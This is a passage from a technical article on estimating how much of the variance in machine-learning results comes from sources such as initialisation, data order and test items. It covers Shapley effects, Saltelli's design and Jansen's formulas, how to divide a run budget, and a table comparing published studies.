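One objection to Shapley effects is that they split interactions evenly by convention and do not predict how much variance fixing a source would remove. In the two-by-two example, initialisation has a Shapley effect of 60%, but fixing it removes only 20% of the variance on average. Data order has a Shapley effect of 40%, but fixing it removes none of the variance on average.

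The justification for the even split is that fixing either source removes their interaction as a separate source of variation, so there is no reason to assign more of it to one than to the other. The Shapley effect also predicts a reduction in variance, though a different one. If a researcher fixes all the sources one after another in random order, a source's Shapley effect is the average reduction at the step that fixes it. Fixing initialisation reduces the variance by 1 if it comes first and by 5 if it comes second, for an average of 3, or 60% of the total.

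Few researchers fix their sources in random order, so in practice the objection holds for the decision it describes. The main share already gives the average share of variance removed by fixing a single source. With two independent sources, the Shapley effect is the average of the main and total shares, so it adds no information. With more sources, it can differ from that average, but it still combines a source's own effect and its interactions in one number. Rabitti and Borgonovo propose a separate index for the interactions in *A Shapley--Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*.

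Shapley effects are more useful when the sources are dependent and cannot be redefined, because main and total shares then lose their usual meaning. Even then, *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) considers reporting two versions of each share instead, one that includes the effects of dependence and one that leaves them out. In the unbalanced table, the model explains 91% of the variance counting the part it shares with the scaffold, and 35% without it. The difference is the variance that cannot be assigned to either source from the data, and reporting only 63% hides it.

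## What it costs to vary everything together

A full crossing takes one run for each combination of configurations, so K sources with c configurations each take c^K runs. Four sources with ten configurations each take 10,000 runs, and a fifth raises the number to 100,000.

The golden-model method grows more slowly. It fills one table of N × M scores per source and adds N × M runs for the golden model, for a total of

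runs = N × M × (K + 1)

Studying four sources takes 5,000 runs with 10 columns and 100 rows, or 1,000 runs with 10 columns and 20 rows. Pecher and colleagues used roughly 1,440 GPU-hours on consumer graphics cards and 4,000 on data-centre chips for all their experiments, and none of their models had more than 13 billion parameters. Studying the three training sources of the image generators would require training 800 networks, even with 20 rows.

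### Saltelli's design and Jansen's formulas

Sensitivity analysts have a cheaper design, usually credited to Andrea Saltelli. It gets both kinds of paired runs described earlier (pairs that differ in one source, and pairs that share only one) from the same set of runs. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, describe the steps:

1. Draw two separate tables of configurations, A and B. Each has N rows and one column per source, so a row specifies a complete run.
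2. For each source, copy A and replace that source's column with the one from B. This gives K hybrid tables.
3. Run the pipeline once for every row of every table, which takes N × (K + 2) runs.
4. For each source, compare the hybrid scores with the A scores and the B scores, row by row.

Here is one row for three training sources, with invented scores:

| Table | Initialisation seed | Data-order seed | Augmentation seed | Score |
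| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 11 | 12 | 13 | 80 |
| B | 21 | 22 | 23 | 83 |
| Hybrid for initialisation | 21 | 12 | 13 | 84 |
| Hybrid for data order | 11 | 22 | 13 | 81 |
| Hybrid for augmentation | 11 | 12 | 23 | 80 |

The first hybrid differs from A only in its initialisation, and it shares only its initialisation with B. Jansen's formulas (1999) use these two comparisons:

total share = average of (A score − hybrid score)² / 2, divided by the total variance

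main share = 1 − average of (B score − hybrid score)² / 2, divided by the total variance

This row contributes (80 − 84)²/2 = 8 to the first average for initialisation and 0.5 to the one for data order. The total shares do not use the B scores, so a researcher who wants only the total shares can skip the B runs and needs only N × (K + 1) runs.

Saltelli's formula for the main share multiplies the B score by the difference between the hybrid and A scores, then averages the products. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) recommends it for small main shares. With accuracies, it is best to subtract the average score first. If they average 80 with a standard deviation of 1, leaving the average in makes the estimate about 80 times noisier.

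### How many runs a variance needs

For n roughly normal scores, the sum of squared deviations divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution, with mean n − 1 and variance 2(n − 1). The estimated variance therefore has a relative error of

√(2/(n − 1))

which gives the 29% quoted earlier for 25 networks. Comparing two sources involves two such errors. The last column shows how many times larger one estimated variance must be than the other before the difference is significant at the usual 95% level:

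| Runs per source | Relative error of each variance | Ratio needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 71% | 9.6 |
| 10 | 47% | 4.0 |
| 25 | 29% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 14% | 1.5 |
| 200 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 1.1 |

Dufour and colleagues rank training noise first, initialisation second and data order third, using about 25 networks for each. The variance from training noise is 1.3 times that from initialisation, far short of the 2.3 needed to distinguish two sources with that many networks. The ratio of training noise to data order only just reaches 2.3, even though it is the most extreme of the three possible comparisons. If the true ratio between training noise and initialisation is 1.3, an experiment would need about 440 networks per source to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

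The five runs per source in *Pre-training under infinite compute* cannot show whether initialisation or data order matters more, because their variances differ by a factor of only 1.1. (When the researchers combined several models into an ensemble, varying the data order helped slightly more.)

Occasional bad runs make a variance harder to estimate than the table suggests. The estimate's error depends on the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a kurtosis of 6 makes the error about 1.6 times as large. Dufour and colleagues saw a similar pattern of bad runs when they varied the data order. Most scores were close together, but a few were much worse.

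### Precision at the same price

Run counts alone are a poor way to compare designs, because some designs reuse the same few configurations. The table below gives the relative error in estimating a source's variance contribution in two extreme cases, when the source acts entirely on its own and when it acts entirely through interactions. It assumes four sources and roughly normal effects.

| Design | Runs | Error, acting on its own | Error, acting through interactions |
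| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full crossing, 10 configurations each | 10,000 | 47% | 16% or less |
| Golden-model method, 100 rows of 10 | 5,000 | 47% | 5% |
| Golden-model method, 20 rows of 10 | 1,000 | 47% | 11% |
| One at a time, 200 runs per source | 1,000 | 10% | depends on the fixed settings |
| Saltelli's design, 200 rows, total shares only | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |

The 47% appears three times because the three designs use only ten configurations of each source, however many rows they have. Pecher and colleagues could remove this limit without any extra runs by drawing ten new configurations for every row, but then they could no longer average the columns to get a main share.

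Saltelli's design also covers more settings of the other sources, which matters when some settings are much more sensitive than others. Suppose a source acts through interactions, and the variance it causes has a standard deviation across settings equal to its mean. With 1,000 runs, the error would be about 27% for the golden-model method and 16% for Saltelli's design.

For K sources, a one-at-a-time study with n runs per source and n reference runs takes n × (K + 1) runs. Estimating all the total shares with Saltelli's design takes the same number, so avoiding the fixed settings requires no extra runs, provided that the program accepts a separate seed for each source.

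*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) tested eight formulas for the total share on thousands of randomly generated functions. Jansen's was among the most accurate. With only 2 to 20 runs per input, its rankings had a typical correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. The correlation would probably be lower for training seeds, because the test functions had up to 100 inputs, a few of which caused most of the variance, whereas three or four training seeds often have similar total shares.

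Estimating main shares precisely takes more runs than estimating total shares. With 200 rows, the estimated main share has an error of about 10 percentage points for a source whose main share is near zero and whose total share is near 100%. In a worked example by Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 10,240 runs on a function with eight inputs gave the most influential input a main share of 72% (95% interval 58% to 85%) and a total share of 80% (73% to 87%). In a small study, the estimated main share can exceed the estimated total share, which is impossible for the true values when the sources are independent.

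If only the main shares matter, another design estimates all of them from 2N runs, however many sources there are. *Adaptive use of replicated Latin Hypercube Designs for computing Sobol' sensitivity indices* (2021) credits the idea to Mara and Joseph (2008). For training seeds, one could list N seeds for each source and use each seed once in a first set of N runs. A second set of N runs uses the same seeds, with each source's list shuffled separately. To estimate the share due to initialisation, one pairs runs from the two sets that have the same initialisation seed. To estimate the share due to data order, one pairs the same runs by data-order seed instead.

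### Training seeds as inputs

No machine-learning study appears to have used these designs on training seeds, although the mathematics allows it. Puy, Becker and colleagues treated a random-number seed as one of eight inputs in their analysis, which took 18,432 simulations. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) describes the same approach for simulators that involve chance, writing the output as a function of the ordinary inputs and a seed.

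*Sensitivity Analysis in the Presence of Intrinsic Stochasticity* (2023), which concerns simulations of fractured rock, objects that a seed is neither observable nor controllable, and that the distance between two seeds has no meaning. The first objection mostly doesn't apply to machine learning, where researchers can set the initialisation and data order exactly. The second does not affect Jansen's formulas, which require only separate random draws. But it does rule out some ways that analysts often reduce the number of runs, such as spreading inputs evenly over their range or interpolating between runs, because seeds 41 and 42 are no more likely to give similar results than any other two seeds.

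Hardware noise has to be measured separately because it varies even between runs that are set up to differ only in initialisation. Jansen's formula therefore gives the total share of the initialisation and the noise together. Measuring the noise alone means rerunning the A rows with unchanged seeds, which takes another N runs. These extra runs would be almost unnecessary for the image generators but essential for Summers and Dinneen's classifiers.

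### Dividing a budget between retraining and resampling

Some sources cost far more to vary than others. Suppose a researcher trains n image generators and scores k sets of images from each. Let σ_T and σ_S be the standard deviations due to training and sampling, and c_T and c_S the costs of one training run and one scored set. Then

variance of the average = (σ_T² + σ_S²/k) / n

cost = n × (c_T + k c_S)

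For a fixed budget, the best k minimises the product of the two, in which n cancels. Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on k, namely kσ_T²c_S and σ_S²c_T/k. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

k = (σ_S / σ_T) × √(c_T / c_S)

Ning and colleagues use the same rule for programs and seeds. Dufour and colleagues measured deviations of 0.438 for training and 0.137 for sampling, so the ratio of sampling to training is 0.31. The best k is 3 if training takes 100 times as much compute as scoring one set of images, and 10, the number they used, if it takes 1,000 times as much.

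The choice hardly matters near the optimum. This table assumes a cost ratio of 100 and a budget that would pay for 25 networks scored ten times each:

| Scored sets per network | Networks | Standard error of the average FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 14 | 0.118 |
| 2,650 | 1 | 0.438 |

Resampling can remove only the 9% of the variance that sampling causes, so it would help little even if it took no compute. Using the whole budget on one network, however, makes the error five times as large.

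Tuning the guidance setting for every score takes about 14 evaluations per search, so each scored set needs about 14 times as much compute. With this tuning, the deviations were 0.050 for training and 0.027 for sampling. The extra compute lowers the best k to between one and two.

The rule also applies to hyperparameter search, which Bouthillier and colleagues either repeated for every run or did only once. If each search takes 200 trials, and the search and the training seeds contribute equal variance, the best plan is about 14 training runs per search, which is far from both of their options.

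### Cheaper experiments and their risks

Messing recommends starting with a small crossed pilot covering the sources that vary in actual use, because one or two of them usually cause most of the variance. In the safety study, the terms involving judges made up 73% of the variance of the score, and between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge. A pilot can find a source that dominates this clearly, but it can't rank sources of similar size. With five configurations of each source, the variances must differ almost tenfold for the pilot to rank them.

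Testing on fewer items saves money when answering questions is the main expense, as with large language models, but it adds noise. At 80% accuracy, drawing a fresh random sample of 1,000 items gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If training seeds cause a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the test items account for 86% of the combined variance. A small test set can also change which sources look important, as happened in the golden-model results for Flan-T5.

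Smaller models are riskier substitutes. After 2 million training steps, the standard deviation of FID between networks was 0.74% of the mean for the smallest image generator and 1.42% for the largest. Using the smallest in place of the largest would understate the relative variance by a factor of almost four. The two sizes in between had 1.24% and 1.72%, so the differences don't follow a simple trend that could be used to correct the estimate. Shorter training is also risky because it can change each source's share of the variance as well as the total, as it did in Jordan's experiments.

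Grouping sources is safer because a group's total share is an upper limit on the total share of each member. With 200 rows, estimating total shares takes 2,200 runs for ten separate sources but only 800 for three groups. If two of the groups have total shares near zero, the researcher can ignore all their members. Splitting a remaining group of four takes another 800 runs, because the A runs can be reused, which brings the whole study to 1,600 runs.

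Existing runs can sometimes replace new ones. With four sources, using the spread of each source's own table in place of the golden model reduces the number of runs by a fifth, but the results may be less accurate. Other methods estimate main shares from existing runs by sorting them into bins according to one source and comparing the bin averages. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) develops these methods for neural networks on analog hardware, where researchers cannot choose the input values. Binning suits prompts or data splits that recur in many runs, but it does not work for seeds that each appear only once, because a bin with a single run has no meaningful average.

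### The designs side by side

The main studies divide by different baselines, so 40% in one row of this table may mean something quite different from 40% in another.

| Study | Sources varied | Runs | Baseline for the fractions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouthillier and colleagues | Data sample, initialisation, data order, augmentation, dropout | 200 per source and task, one at a time; hyperparameter searches separately | Variance from resampling the data |
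| Summers and Dinneen | Initialisation, data order, augmentation, GPU operations | 100 per source, 100 with all varied | All sources varied |
| Jordan | Initialisation, data order, augmentation | 4,000 per condition | All sources varied |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | Initialisation, data order | 5 per condition | Both sources varied |
| Pecher and colleagues, in-context learning | Label selection, data split, example order, example choice | 200 per source, 200 for the golden model | Standard deviation of the golden model |
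| Pecher and colleagues, fine-tuning | Label selection, data split, data order, initialisation | 1,000 per source, 1,000 for the golden model | Standard deviation of the golden model |
| Dufour and colleagues | Initialisation, data order, training noise, sampling | 24–25 networks per condition; 10 × 15 crossing | All training sources varied |
| Boquet and colleagues | Seeds, hyperparameters, reruns | 9,000 | Sum of components, without algorithm and optimiser |
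| Hagmann and colleagues | Test items, regularisation, noise distribution, seeds | 30 trained models | Sum of components |
| Haase and colleagues | Language models, prompts, repeated runs | 12 × 10 × 100 | Variance of one response |
| Wang | Questions, answers | About 1,000 answers per question on MATH500 | Variance of one answer or of a paired difference |
| Romanou and colleagues | Questions, alterations to the prompt | One per version of each question | Variance of one answer |
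| Messing, safety | Items, prompts, judges, temperatures, repeats | 50,760 labels | Variance of the benchmark score |
| Zhu and colleagues | Questions, answers, judges | 5 judges on 80 or 50 items, for each of 5 models | Variance of one model's benchmark score |
| Hardy and colleagues | Tasks, benchmarks, models, scaffolds | 29,923 attempts, in an incomplete table | Sum of components, mostly in log-odds |
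| Bjarnason and colleagues | Repeated runs | 60,000 attempts | None; they report the spread of scores |
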